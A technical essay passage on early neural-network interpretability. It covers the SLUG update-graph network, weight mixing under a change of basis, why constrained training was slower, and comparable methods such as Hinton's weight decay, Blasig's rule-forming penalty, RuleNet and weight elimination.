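If every action's matrix changes in this way, with the same Q, the new network tracks the world exactly as the old one did. Mozer and Bachrach state this result for matrices that form an update graph. But the derivation doesn't depend on each row having a single 1, so the result also holds for the three-unit network with its weight of −1.

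The only other restriction is that the output unit must have the same value in x′ as in x, because training compares its activity directly with the sensor. In the three-unit network, the first row of Q therefore has to be (1, 0, 0). The six numbers in the other two rows can have any values for which Q\* exists, so infinitely many sets of weights give identical predictions.

#### An example with three units

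Suppose that Q leaves the output unit alone and rotates the other two:

| New unit ↓ / Old unit → | CUR | UP | DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Unit A now holds 0.6 × UP + 0.8 × DOWN, and unit B holds −0.8 × UP + 0.6 × DOWN. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the left inverse is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. It recovers the old values as UP = 0.6 × A − 0.8 × B and DOWN = 0.8 × A + 0.6 × B.

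The new weights follow from these two equations. In the readable network, moving up gives CUR the old value of UP, so the output unit's new row is (0, 0.6, −0.8). The new value of A is 0.6 times the new UP plus 0.8 times the new DOWN. These are the old DOWN and the old CUR, so A becomes

0.8 × CUR + 0.6 × (0.8 × A + 0.6 × B) = 0.8 × CUR + 0.48 × A + 0.36 × B

The same working for B completes the matrix for moving up, shown here beside the one for toggling:

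| To ↓ / From → | U: Output | U: A | U: B | T: Output | T: A | T: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.64 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The toggle matrix is unchanged because toggling affects only the current light, which Q does not mix with the others. The matrix for moving up now has eight nonzero entries instead of three.

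To check a prediction, take the state used before, with the current light on, the next one up off and the next one down on. In the readable network this is (+1, −1, +1). Moving up gives (−1, +1, +1), so the network predicts a dark room. In the rotated network the same state is (1, 0.2, 1.4), and the first row of the matrix gives

0 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.12 − 1.12 = −1

The prediction is again a dark room. The other two rows give 1.4 for A and −0.2 for B, which are the correct mixtures of the two lit rooms above and below. The network can therefore continue for any number of steps without error.

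The squared weights in each rotated row still sum to 1, which is one of the three conditions in constrained training. For unit A, 0.8² + 0.48² + 0.36² = 1. The penalty on this matrix would be zero, so the penalty alone could not have steered training away from it. The projection would have excluded it because the rows contain negative weights and do not sum to 1.

#### Did mixing affect the published weights?

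Every network in this family has the same prediction error, so training to reduce that error does not favor the readable one. Six units allow even more solutions, because Q then has more rows than columns and therefore many left inverses. The weights of 5 and −4 on duplicate units come from an unusual left inverse.

It is less clear how mixed the weights printed by Mozer and Bachrach were. They say the six-unit diagram is hard to interpret because of complementation links and surplus units. They later use the change of basis to explain why the constraints made learning harder, but they do not show that the six-unit matrices are a mixed version of simpler ones. The three-unit network was equally free to mix its two hidden units, yet the solutions they describe had recognisable links. Their one printed example of mixing comes from a network with Q built in. Mixing may have contributed to the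 six-unit weights, but there is better evidence for the other two causes.

### Were the weights uninterpretable?

The network was "not readily interpreted", but Mozer and Bachrach still understood a good deal of it. They identified its complementation links and worked out what had happened to the surplus units. They also valued the links, which can halve the number of nodes for many environments. In their earlier account, they say that suggesting such generalisations is perhaps the greatest virtue of the connectionist approach.

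The unconstrained solution was a simpler model of the world than the researchers had expected, with three working units instead of six. Its weights were hard to read partly because the researchers were looking for an update graph. Once a reader allows for links that reverse a value, the three-unit weights are as easy to follow as the constrained ones. Understanding the structure better helps less with surplus or mixed units, because an entry such as 0.48 does not correspond to any link in either version of the graph.

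A person can still calculate some facts from mixed weights. Multiplying three copies of the readable matrix for moving up gives the identity matrix. The same is true of the rotated matrix, since each Q\* cancels the Q next to it. This shows that three moves up have no overall effect, as one would expect of three rooms in a ring. Mozer and Bachrach likewise mention that linearity allows the matrices to be analysed with the tools of linear algebra. The rotated weights still don't show which unit stands for which light, because here no single unit does.

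The output unit does not have this problem because the sensor fixes its meaning. If the robot could sense all three lights at once, all three units would be output units, Q would have to be the identity matrix, and a three-unit network could predict correctly only with the readable weights. Mozer and Bachrach trained SLUG on a 32-room world in which it could sense every light, but they did not print the resulting weights. Littman and Sutton's *Predictive Representations of State* later extended the idea to facts that the robot cannot sense immediately. Building on Rivest and Schapire's work, it uses linear models whose state consists of predictions about observations. In the three-room world, tying the two hidden units to the results of the tests "U?" and "D?" would rule out the rotation.

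### What changes with nonlinear units?

Most neural networks have nonlinear units, which pass their total through a curve, commonly tanh, which is S-shaped and runs from −1 to +1. General mixing stops working in such networks because mixing before the curve gives a different result from mixing after it. Suppose two units each receive a total of 1. Mixing the totals with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and then applying tanh gives tanh(1.4), or about 0.89. Applying tanh first and then mixing gives 1.4 × tanh(1), or about 1.07, which is more than any tanh unit can produce.

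Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, use a single unit to explain what ambiguity remains in the weights. The unit multiplies its input by b and applies an activation function, and the network multiplies the result by c. If the unit is linear, only the product of b and c matters, so b = 1 and c = 2 behave the same as b = 2 and c = 1. With tanh and an input of 1, the first pair gives about 1.52 and the second about 0.96. In general, the slope of the response at zero determines cb, and the third derivative there determines cb³. Dividing cb³ by cb gives b², which leaves only the sign of b undecided. That sign can't be recovered because reversing the sign of tanh's input reverses the sign of its output, so reversing the signs of both b and c has no effect.

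They prove a similar result for whole recurrent networks that run in continuous time. Except for certain sets of weights, two such networks that behave the same have the same number of units and the same weights, though the units may be in a different order and some may have the signs of all their incoming and outgoing weights reversed. If the activation function is not odd, only the order can differ.

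Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* covers networks that, like SLUG, run in discrete time steps. They call their result "totally different" from the linear one, where any change of basis gives an equivalent network. A network with three units has 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent forms instead of infinitely many. The theorem does not apply directly to a nonlinear version of SLUG, because it covers networks in which the input is added to each unit's total, whereas SLUG's input selects a weight matrix. It also requires every unit to feed an output directly, but SLUG's hidden units can affect the prediction only through the output unit.

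*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) reports the same two freedoms in feedback-free networks of any depth, under conditions that exclude redundant units. It contrasts tanh units with ReLU units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving its outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network does. A reader can therefore learn little from the size of a single weight in a ReLU network without comparing it with the weights on the other side of the unit.

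Changing signs can also alter how a reader interprets a network. The symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1986 had sigmoid units running from 0 to 1, so reversing a hidden unit also requires changing the output unit's bias. If the first hidden unit's incoming weights and bias change sign, its outgoing weight changes from −8.8 to 8.8 and the output bias drops from 6.4 to −2.4. The network's answers stay the same, but the two hidden units now have almost identical input weights, so the natural explanation changes. One hidden unit comes on when the weighted sum of the inputs is above a small negative threshold, the other comes on when it is above a small positive one, and the output unit detects sums between the two thresholds.

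Surplus units remain a problem whatever the activation function. If two tanh units have the same incoming weights and biases, they have the same activity, so a total outgoing weight of 1 can still be split as 5 and −4. The uniqueness results exclude such networks. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* rules out pairs of units in the same layer whose incoming weights and biases match or are exact opposites. For networks with one hidden layer, *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that removing the redundant units leaves the smallest possible number of hidden units, with weights that are unique apart from order and sign. A similar standard for SLUG would treat a light and its complement as one unit. The surplus units would then be in the update graph that Mozer and Bachrach had set out to find, not in the three-unit solution.

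A network with nonlinear units can also learn an unexpected structure. Albertini and Sontag's theorems apply to networks that respond identically to every possible input, but a training set may contain too few examples to determine how a network responds to other inputs. Two networks can then agree on every training example but respond differently to other inputs and reach their answers in different ways. Even if the weights were unique, they might not take the form a reader expects.

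## How much slower was constrained training, and why?

Mozer and Bachrach first published the three-room figures in 1989. Training took about 6,000 steps with the constraints and did not succeed from every starting point, whereas without them it took about 300 steps from any starting point. They repeated the figures in 1991, with a footnote joking that a connectionist network needs "about 6,000 trials" to change a light bulb.

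The 300 is better supported than the 6,000. It rounds a median of 298 over 25 runs, all judged by the test of 2,500 further correct predictions. Mozer and Bachrach give no median, number of runs or count of failed starting points for the 6,000. They also don't say whether it marks the start of correct predictions or the moment when the weights had settled at 0 and 1, which could come much later. The slowdown in this world was therefore roughly twentyfold, with a wide margin of error either way.

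### Four rooms

The four-room world gives better evidence. Its update graph has eight nodes, so a constrained network needs at least eight units. Mozer and Bachrach trained constrained networks of two sizes, 25 times each, and stopped any run that had not succeeded after 100,000 steps. They also trained unconstrained networks with 4 to 20 units:

| Units | Unconstrained: median steps | Constrained: successful runs |
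|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,028 | too few units |
| 6 | 1,380 | too few units |
| 8 | 1,509 | 3 of 25 |
| 10 | 1,496 | not reported |
| 12 | 1,484 | not reported |
| 14 | 1,630 | not reported |
| 16 | 1,522 | 21 of 25 |
| 18 | 1,515 | not reported |
| 20 | 1,565 | not reported |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 3 successes and 21, even with only 25 runs each. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two success rates are roughly 3 to 31 per cent and 64 to 95 per cent.

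With eight units, 22 of the 25 constrained runs had not finished after 100,000 steps, so the median must be more than 66 times the unconstrained median of 1,509. Adding one room therefore seems to have increased the slowdown from the constraints at least threefold. Some of the failed runs may have been permanently stuck. With 16 units most runs succeeded, but Mozer and Bachrach don't say how many steps they took.

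Comparing networks of equal size also gives the unconstrained one an advantage. It can use complementation links, so it needs only four of its eight units, while the constrained network needs all eight. In the three-room comparison, the unconstrained network has three spare units and the constrained one has none. With no spare units, the unconstrained network took 2,028 steps, about a third more than with eight units. Spare units sped up training for both networks, but much more for the constrained one.

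### Comparison with a symbolic algorithm

Rivest and Schapire's own algorithm for learning update graphs uses no weights. It runs experiments to find out which tests are equivalent. The robot cannot return to an earlier state to try a second test, so the algorithm has to work out the result of one test without running it. One way is to repeat an action until the sensor readings settle into a cycle. To compare "U?" with "DD?" in the three-room world, the robot keeps moving up until the pattern is clear enough to predict the reading after one more move up. It then moves down twice instead and reads the sensor. A mismatch would prove that the tests differ, but a match only makes it more likely that they are equivalent, so the robot repeats the experiment from other states.

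Mozer and Bachrach compared the number of actions that this algorithm needed with the median for SLUG over 25 runs. They used the unconstrained version of SLUG throughout:

| World | Rivest and Schapire's algorithm | SLUG without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Little prince | 200 | 91 |
| Three rooms | not available | 298 |
| Four rooms | 1,388 | 1,509 |
| 6 × 6 grid | not available | 8,142 |
| Car radio | 27,695 | 8,167 |
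| 32 rooms | 52,436 | fails |

The four-room result is best treated as a draw between SLUG and the symbolic algorithm. Mozer and Bachrach's 1989 paper gave SLUG's median as 1,308, slightly ahead of the symbolic algorithm, but in 1991 they gave 1,509, slightly behind it. They don't explain the change. The later figure is for the network with eight units, and none of the other network sizes in the 1991 series has a median of 1,308.

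SLUG's clearest advantage over Rivest and Schapire's algorithm is on the car radio problem, where it needed less than a third as many actions. Counting actions overstates that advantage, however, because SLUG reads its sensors after every action, while their algorithm took only 9,557 readings in 27,695 actions. SLUG needed about 15 per cent fewer readings.

The symbolic algorithm's figures also depended on its implementation. Rivest and Schapire report two versions. The one that compares many tests in a single experiment learned the 32-room world in 52,436 actions, while the other needed 270,771. In the little prince world the two versions took 900 and 303 actions, and the 200 in the table is a later result that Schapire supplied. When Bachrach ran the algorithm himself, he could not get close to the published performance. Mozer and Bachrach attributed this to his lack of practice in adjusting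 its settings. For the comparison, the algorithm was also given the exact number of nodes in advance. SLUG had some of the same help, since its designers usually used the number of nodes to choose how far back to propagate errors.

Even with random actions, SLUG did surprisingly well against a symbolic algorithm that plans its experiments. Mozer and Bachrach conjecture that SLUG benefits from evaluating many hypotheses in parallel. It adjusts nearly all its weights after each action, while the symbolic algorithm tests one or a few possible regularities at a time.

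SLUG failed to learn a ring of 32 rooms even with the weight constraints off, so the constraints did not cause the failure. Random actions stop working when the world is large and the sensor shows little of it. A robot that chooses at random between moving up, moving down and toggling needs 384 actions on average to reach the opposite room. At the usual setting, SLUG would propagate errors back through 63 steps, in which the robot typically ends up only six or seven rooms from where it began. Training would therefore rarely link what the robot did in one part of the ring to what it later saw in another. When Mozer and Bachrach let the robot sense all 32 lights at once, SLUG learned in a median of 1,209 steps.

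The symbolic algorithm produces an update graph, which is readable by construction, and it learned the four-room world in 1,388 actions. Constrained SLUG usually had no solution after 100,000. Constrained training was therefore slow because it searched for a readable model by making small weight changes under these particular constraints, not because readable models of this world are inherently slow to learn.

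### Few solutions among many

Mozer and Bachrach's explanation for the slowdown is that many sets of weights predict the world correctly, but only a few of them are update graphs, and the constraints prevent SLUG from finding the others.

They don't count the solutions, but the count is simple for six units in the three-room world. The constraints allow only 120 isolated solutions, one for each assignment of roles to the five hidden units. Without the constraints, a change of basis Q turns any of these into other solutions. The sensor fixes the row of Q for the output unit, which leaves five rows of six numbers. These 30 numbers can take any values that keep Q invertible, and different values always give different weights, so these solutions form a continuous family with 30 dimensions. That family doesn't include the solutions with complementation links.

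Having many solutions doesn't guarantee fast training, because training still has to reach one of them through small changes to the starting weights. Linear units don't make the problem easy either. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) deals with linear second-order networks, which are built much like SLUG. Learning a linear network without feedback amounts to linear regression, but with feedback the task is far from trivial. The paper presents what its authors believe is the first consistent algorithm for it, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows.

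Mozer and Bachrach partly tested their explanation. They trained a network to learn Q and a constrained set of matrices together, so it could approach an update graph through mixed weights. This "did help somewhat", but the network still learned less well than with no constraints. The test allowed only some of the alternatives because Q had to be orthogonal, which limits it to rotations and reflections. The underlying matrices also had no negative weights, so the network still had to find all six nodes.

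### Learning to toggle without negative weights

The need for six nodes may explain more of the slowdown than the number of solutions. Neither paper makes this argument, but it follows from the training procedure. The output unit holds the sensor's reading before the robot toggles the switch and should hold the opposite value afterwards. An unconstrained network can learn this directly by moving the output unit's weight on itself towards −1. About a third of actions are toggles, and each one provides evidence for this weight even if every hidden unit is still wrong.

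A constrained network can only lower the same weight to 0. To predict the result of a toggle, it needs a hidden unit that already holds the opposite of the current light. After a move, that unit must get its value from another hidden unit, which must hold the opposite of a light the robot could not sense. The toggle row is useful only once the rows for moving are right, and the sensor gives no direct evidence about most of those rows. The network must also learn 18 rows across its three matrices, compared with 9 in the three-unit solution.

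### Strengthening the wrong link

The length penalty may have added to the difficulty, though this is also an inference from the method, since Mozer and Bachrach did not study the penalty's effect separately. The penalty depends only on the weights in the row, so it favours the largest weight whether or not that link predicts anything. In the earlier example, lengthening the row (0.65, 0.35, 0) by 10 per cent and projecting it gave (0.665, 0.335, 0), which is a move in the wrong direction if the second link is the correct one.

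This effect is stronger early in training, because the penalty is steeper for short rows. At the same learning rate, one update would lengthen a row of (0.30, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14, 0.10, 0.06) by about 34 per cent. After projection, the row would be roughly (0.35, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13, 0.08, 0.02). At this stage, the order of the weights mostly reflects their random starting values.

The prediction error can correct a wrong choice, but much more effectively for some rows than for others. Moving a link from one unit to another means passing through a row like (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the penalty is about 0.09. A completely wrong prediction, +1 instead of −1, has a squared error of 4, so the penalty is comparatively small for the rows that feed the output unit. The correction is weaker for hidden units. With six units the starting weights average 1/6, so only about a sixth of the error reaches a typical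 hidden unit one step back. The correction to each weight is also proportional to the activity of the sending unit, which is close to 0 in an untrained network, while the penalty acts on every row at every step.

A different penalty would probably have had the same problem. Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, show that when weights are non-negative and have a fixed sum, no penalty that favours sparse solutions, those with few nonzero weights, can be convex. A convex penalty's value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Since (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a convex penalty cannot be lower for both single-link rows than for the even split. Li and colleagues propose penalties based on the squared length, which favour long rows as SLUG's does.

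A penalty that favours single links therefore has a low point for each possible link, including the wrong ones. In the three-room network, each of the 18 rows has six such points, giving 6¹⁸ (about 100 trillion) combinations. The penalty is zero for all of them, but only 120 predict the world correctly.

If this is what went wrong, the rows of weights in the failed runs should have settled on single links to the wrong units instead of staying spread over many units. Mozer and Bachrach don't describe those weights.

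### Why spare units could help

Mozer and Bachrach report that extra units greatly improved constrained training in the four-room world, but they don't say why, and counting solutions doesn't settle the question. The seven hidden roles can be assigned in 5,040 ways in the 8-unit network, which has seven hidden units, and in more than 32 million ways in the 16-unit network, which has 15. But the number of wrong arrangements grows even faster, so a random choice of single links would be less likely to be right in the larger network.

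A better explanation may be that a larger network can work even if some of its units are wrong. A network with exactly eight units needs all of them, so if one settles on the wrong source, training has to move that link, against the penalty, before the network can work. A network with 16 units can do without the faulty unit and take the value from another that happened to start closer to the right role. Spare width may or may not help transformers trained with sparse weights for the same reason.

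The spare units double the number of rows a person has to read, from 24 to 48, but the constraints limit the extra work. Every row still has a single link once training has succeeded, so a reader can start at the output unit, follow the links backwards and ignore any unit the links don't reach. Two units may hold the same value, but each still copies one source. An unconstrained network can't be read this way, because its surplus units can have large weights that cancel out.

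### Where the constraints helped

Once the network was close to an exact solution, the constraints locked it onto that solution, so they did not slow every part of training. Mozer and Bachrach also write that the constraints seemed to help SLUG discover a solution only in "extremely small environments". They don't name these environments or give figures, but the remark suggests that the constraints can help more than they hinder when there are few wrong links to choose from.

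The free weights, by contrast, needed a learning rate tied to the prediction error. Every 100 steps, the program updated the rate by averaging its current value with one proportional to the mean squared error over those steps. Mozer and Bachrach chose the starting rate and the constant of proportionality after several trial runs, but found a wide range of values worked about equally well. They don't describe the schedule for the constrained runs, so the two versions may have differed in more than their constraints.

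This difference probably accounts for little of the twentyfold gap. In the three-room world, the median unconstrained run took 298 steps, and the program adjusted the rate only twice in that time. In the little prince world, the median unconstrained run took 91 steps and ended before the first adjustment. The falling rate can't have helped those networks much in finding a solution, although it may have helped them keep it during the 2,500 correct predictions that followed. A poorly chosen starting rate could still have slowed the constrained runs, and Mozer and Bachrach don't report how carefully they tuned it.

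### Which constraint caused the slowdown?

Mozer and Bachrach report results with all three conditions or with none, so we can't tell from their experiments which condition caused the slowdown. The explanations above point to different conditions, and they could have tested each explanation with a small change to the program. If the main problem was learning to toggle, allowing each row a single weight of either 1 or −1 should have removed most of the slowdown while keeping the weights readable. If it was the length penalty, introducing the penalty gradually, after the prediction error had fallen, should have helped even without negative weights.

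The evidence for the slowdown also comes from a narrow range of tasks. The only numerical results for constrained training are for rings of three and four rooms, both learned by the same kind of linear network. Mozer and Bachrach give no results for constrained training on the car radio, where some actions can't be undone, or on the grid, where the robot has many sensors. More sensors would fix the meaning of more units, so the constraints might slow training less on the grid.

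The benefit of the constraints is even harder to measure than the cost. Mozer and Bachrach judged readability by inspecting the weights, and they did not test how quickly or accurately readers could understand a network. In the three-room world, removing the spare units produced weights that they could read without constraints. If the same was true of four rooms, the unconstrained network with four units reached a readable solution in a median of 2,028 steps, about 500 more than the one with eight. But they don't print the four-unit network's weights, and choosing four units requires knowing the size of the solution beforehand.

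## What did other early networks pay for readable weights?

SLUG is unusual because Mozer and Bachrach trained it both with and without the restrictions and reported how long each version took. Other researchers of the time also changed their training procedures to get networks that people could understand, but they wrote more about accuracy than about training time. Their results are relevant to why SLUG was slow because many of them used looser restrictions or imposed them later in training.

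### Weight decay in the family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and has to turn on the output unit for each person who has that relationship to the first, in this case Colin's aunts. Hinton used 100 of the trees' 104 facts of this kind for training.

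Each person and each relationship has its own input unit, so the inputs don't encode anyone's age or nationality. The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups lead to a central layer of 12 units, then to a layer of six, and finally to the 24 output units. A later review, *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), describes the six hidden units for people as a bottleneck. Everything the network uses about a person has to pass through them, so it has to describe people by shared features.

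Hinton added weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update, the program shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent, which amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

Without decay, the size of a weight can mislead a reader about which inputs the network needs. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four inputs. The first always matched the correct output, so the network could have ignored the second, which had a correlation of only 0.6 with the output. Yet the weights reflected the correlations in the training data, averaging 3.15 on the first input and 1.23 on the second over 100 runs.

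With decay, a weight can keep its size only if training keeps restoring what decay removes. Suppose that shrinking a weight w slightly would raise the error at a rate g. On each sweep, training then increases the weight's size by k × g, where k depends on the learning rate, and decay reduces it by 0.002 × |w|. The weight stops changing when these are equal:

k g = 0.002 |w|, so |w| = 500 k g

For most of the training, Hinton used a learning rate of 0.01 and carried nine tenths of each weight change over into the next one. A steady change therefore builds up to ten times its original size, which makes k = 0.1 and |w| = 50g. If a weight of 5 shrank, the error would begin to rise at a rate of 0.1 per unit of weight; for a weight of 1, the rate would be 0.02. A weight that makes no difference to the error fades towards zero. The final size of a weight therefore shows how useful it is, but only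 in terms of how much a slight reduction would raise the error. Removing the weight altogether could have a much larger or smaller effect.

Hinton displays the weights as rectangles, with each English person's weight directly above that of the Italian in the same position. A reader can see at once that unit 1 encodes nationality, because its weights differ between the two rows. Most of the other units respond alike to the two counterparts. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. (The caption in the 1989 review lists unit 4 instead.) None of these features was explicit in the training examples.

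The weights also showed, unexpectedly, that none of the six units encodes the person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female. One of the six relationship units encodes only the sex of the answer.

The weights in these diagrams are easy to read partly because each belongs to a named person or relationship. The diagrams cover 216 of the network's 576 connection weights, and Hinton doesn't interpret the weights into or out of the central layer. He also doesn't show the weights the network learned without decay, so it is hard to tell how much of the readability came from decay and how much from the bottleneck and the single-person inputs.

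Decay can also make a network harder to read. Hinton found that it sometimes gave two units very similar weights, each half the size they would be if one unit did the whole job. This happens because decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and a weight of 4 adds 16 to that sum while two weights of 2 add only 8. A reader who judges a unit's usefulness by the size of its weights will underrate both units. SLUG's length penalty had the opposite effect, favouring a single large weight in each row.

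### Did weight decay slow the training?

Hinton reports that the network needed 573 sweeps to reach negligible error without decay, and that he ran it for 1,500 sweeps with decay to get the weights in the diagram. These figures don't show how much decay slowed training, because 1,500 is the length of the whole run and Hinton doesn't say when the error became negligible during it.

He may have needed the extra sweeps mainly to make the diagram clear. A useless weight loses 0.2 per cent of its size per sweep, so it would still be at about 32 per cent of its starting size after 573 sweeps, compared with 5 per cent after 1,500. The network could have been giving correct answers long before decay shrank the weights it did not need to near zero.

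Both figures may also be wrong. Melz (1992) repeated the simulation with Hinton's settings in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, and four runs averaged about 15,000 sweeps. According to a footnote, Hinton confirmed that his published training times were "probably erroneous".

Melz also ran a better comparison, training the network with and without decay. He used a faster variant of back-propagation and stopped every run when the prediction error fell below the same level or after 4,000 sweeps. Learning took longer with decay. Melz attributes this to a conflict between predicting the examples, which requires large weights, and decay, which drives all weights towards zero.

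The weight decay that slowed training also improved generalization, a benefit separate from readability. When Melz left four Italian facts out of the training set, the network got three of them right with decay and none without it. Increasing the decay further helped little, because it also worsened performance on the training examples.

Melz tested another restriction that slowed training less. A separate program first worked out which Italian corresponds to each English person. During training, a hard constraint then forced five of the six person units to give equal weights to both members of each pair. The sixth unit had fixed weights of +10 from every English person and −10 from every Italian, so its meaning was known in advance. Melz applied similar constraints on the output side.

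Networks with these tied weights learned more slowly than unrestricted ones but faster than those with decay, and they got all four missing facts right. Melz argues that tying the weights does not conflict with the task, because the two family trees have the same shape. He wanted the networks to generalise better, meaning to answer correctly on cases outside the training set, but the constraint also gave one unit a meaning that a reader could rely on.

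A lack of conflict can't be the whole explanation, since SLUG's constraints were also compatible with perfect predictions. Another difference is that Melz's constraint left less to learn by reducing the number of separate weights into the person units from 144 to 60, whereas SLUG's constraints doubled the number of units that the three-room world required.

### Weights that translate into rules

A reader of Hinton's diagram still has to work out what a unit does from weights of many sizes. Blasig, in *GDS* (1993), tried to make this unnecessary by training networks that could be rewritten directly as IF-THEN rules. Blasig added a training penalty on weights that rules could not express, whereas other methods extracted rules from a network after ordinary training.

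The condition in a rule is either true or false, but a tanh unit can also take any value in between. Blasig therefore wanted every unit to be almost fully on or off, whatever its input. His penalty pushes each weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and each bias towards −3 or 3. When the weights and biases are at these values and the incoming activities are all −1 or +1, the weighted sum is a multiple of 6, and adding the bias gives a total at least 3 away from zero. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995, the unit's output is then within about 0.005 of −1 or 1.

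The resulting weights are easy to translate into logic. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each +1 when on and −1 when off, and both have a weight of 6. With a bias of −3, the unit's total is 9 if both inputs are on, −3 if one is on and −15 if neither is, so it computes "A and B". With a bias of +3, the totals are 15, 3 and −9, so it computes "A or B".

Rules with more conditions can need larger biases. For example, a unit that requires three inputs to be on together needs a bias of −9. Blasig warns that large biases may slow or even block learning. He avoids them by adding input units that are always on. A weight of −6 from one of these units plus a bias of −3 has the same effect as a bias of −9.

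The penalty on a weight w depends on whether its size has passed a threshold θ:

- |w|, if |w| is below θ
- the distance between |w| and 6, if |w| is θ or more

The penalty on a bias is the distance between its size and 3.

The starting weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and θ starts at 1.5, so at first the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. Unlike Hinton's decay, this pull does not weaken as the weight shrinks, so it can remove small weights completely. Blasig lowers θ by 0.5 per cent after every 100 training examples. He observed that weights that passed the threshold quickly reached 6 or −6, and few fell back.

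Like SLUG's length penalty, this one strengthens weights that are already large, but Blasig introduced it more carefully. The penalty has no influence at the start of training. After every 100 examples, its influence grows by a small amount if the prediction error is below a chosen tolerance and shrinks by the same amount if the error is above it. The weights can therefore move towards a good solution before the penalty begins to favour the large ones. SLUG might have benefited from a similar schedule, but Blasig gives no training times, so it is unclear whether the schedule made learning faster.

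#### What the rules cost in accuracy

Blasig's first task was to find the boundaries between two types of DNA sequence, exons and introns. The network took the 30 letters on either side of a position as input and classified the position as a change from exon to intron, a change from intron to exon, or neither. It began with 20 hidden units and about 5,000 adjustable values. After training, only 61 weights were nonzero and three hidden units remained in use.

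The rules fit in five lines. One hidden unit, for example, turns on when the letters to the right of the position match the pattern GTAXG (X is any letter) with at most one mismatch. If this unit and a second unit are both on, the network classifies the position as a change from exon to intron. If the first unit is off and a third is on, it classifies the position as a change from intron to exon.

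This network was wrong on 6.75 per cent of the test cases, compared with 6.77 per cent for ordinary back-propagation. With about 1,900 test cases, the difference is less than one case. The restricted network made more errors on positions that were not boundaries and fewer on both types of boundary. ID3, which learns decision trees that people can also read, had an error rate of 10.56 per cent. Blasig seems to have taken the figures for the other methods from a public data repository, so they may come from different test cases.

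The second task was to predict whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months, using 14 economic time series. Training again left three hidden units and set 90 per cent of the weights to zero. According to one of the resulting rules, rates will fall if at least three of these conditions hold:

- The estimate of the business climate has risen by less than 1.76 per cent.
- Treasury bond yields were above 7.36 per cent eleven months ago.
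- Treasury bond yields were above 8.2 per cent twelve months ago.
- Foreign investment has risen by less than 60 million marks.

If the rules disagree, the network takes a majority vote.

Blasig's network had an error rate of 25 per cent, against about 20 per cent for an ordinary network. Blasig accepts the higher error rate in exchange for a compact set of rules, but the evidence for this trade-off is weak. The test set contained only about 45 months, so the gap comes to about two predictions. The ordinary network also received the economic figures directly, whereas Blasig's had to convert them into on-or-off values first.

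Blasig also points out that networks with graded units can compute some functions that networks of the same layout with all-or-none units cannot, however long they are trained. If training can't reduce the prediction error and the penalty together, he suggests, the task may need a different type of rule. Similarly, SLUG could find the three-unit solution to the three-room world only when links were allowed to reverse a value.

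### Putting rules back into the network

RuleNet is the clearest case where such a restriction may have helped learning. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, trained it to manipulate strings of symbols in an artificial domain. The network learns condition-action rules, which specify what to do to a string that meets a certain condition. It also learns to group symbols that the rules treat alike.

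At various points during training, the program extracts explicit rules from the network's connection strengths and injects them back into the network. McMillan and colleagues call this "iterative projection". *The Connectionist Scientist Game* compares the cycle to scientific work. The extracted rules are hypotheses about the domain, and putting them back into the network tests them, because further training can refine them.

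McMillan and colleagues report that RuleNet learned and generalised better than other neural networks, and they attribute this to the injected rules. If they are right, making a network readable does not always impair its learning. However, they compared RuleNet with "alternative neural net approaches", so its design could account for some of the difference.

RuleNet may have avoided SLUG's problem because it projected its weights less often. SLUG projected every row after every update, whereas RuleNet's weights can change many times between projections, so small corrections can add up to a different rule. A wrong rule then does less harm, as long as training can move the weights far enough away from it before the next extraction.

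The task probably helped as well. An artificial string domain can follow exact rules, so a correct rule also applies to strings the network has not yet seen. Injecting such a rule gives the network information it would otherwise have to learn from many examples. In a domain with many exceptions, the same procedure could impose a simple but incorrect rule.

### Smaller networks

Some researchers removed weights or units mainly to improve generalisation. A network with too many adjustable weights can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A smaller network also gives a person less to read, but the remaining weights are not necessarily clearer.

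#### Weight elimination

Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman used weight elimination to predict the number of sunspots in the coming year from the numbers in the previous 12. Their account appears in *Connectionist Models*, which Touretzky, Elman and colleagues (1991) edited. At its usual setting, the method adds this penalty for each weight:

λ w² / (1 + w²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each large weight adds nearly λ and very small weights add almost nothing, so the total is roughly λ times the number of large weights.

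This removes the incentive to split a large weight between two units. A weight of 4 adds 0.94λ to the penalty, while two weights of 2 add 1.6λ. Splitting still lowers the penalty for weights smaller than about 1.4. But a weight's size is a less direct measure of its usefulness than it is with Hinton's decay. The penalty pulls hardest on weights of about 0.6, and its pull on a weight of 4 is less than a twentieth as strong. A weight can therefore stay large even if reducing it slightly would hardly affect the error.

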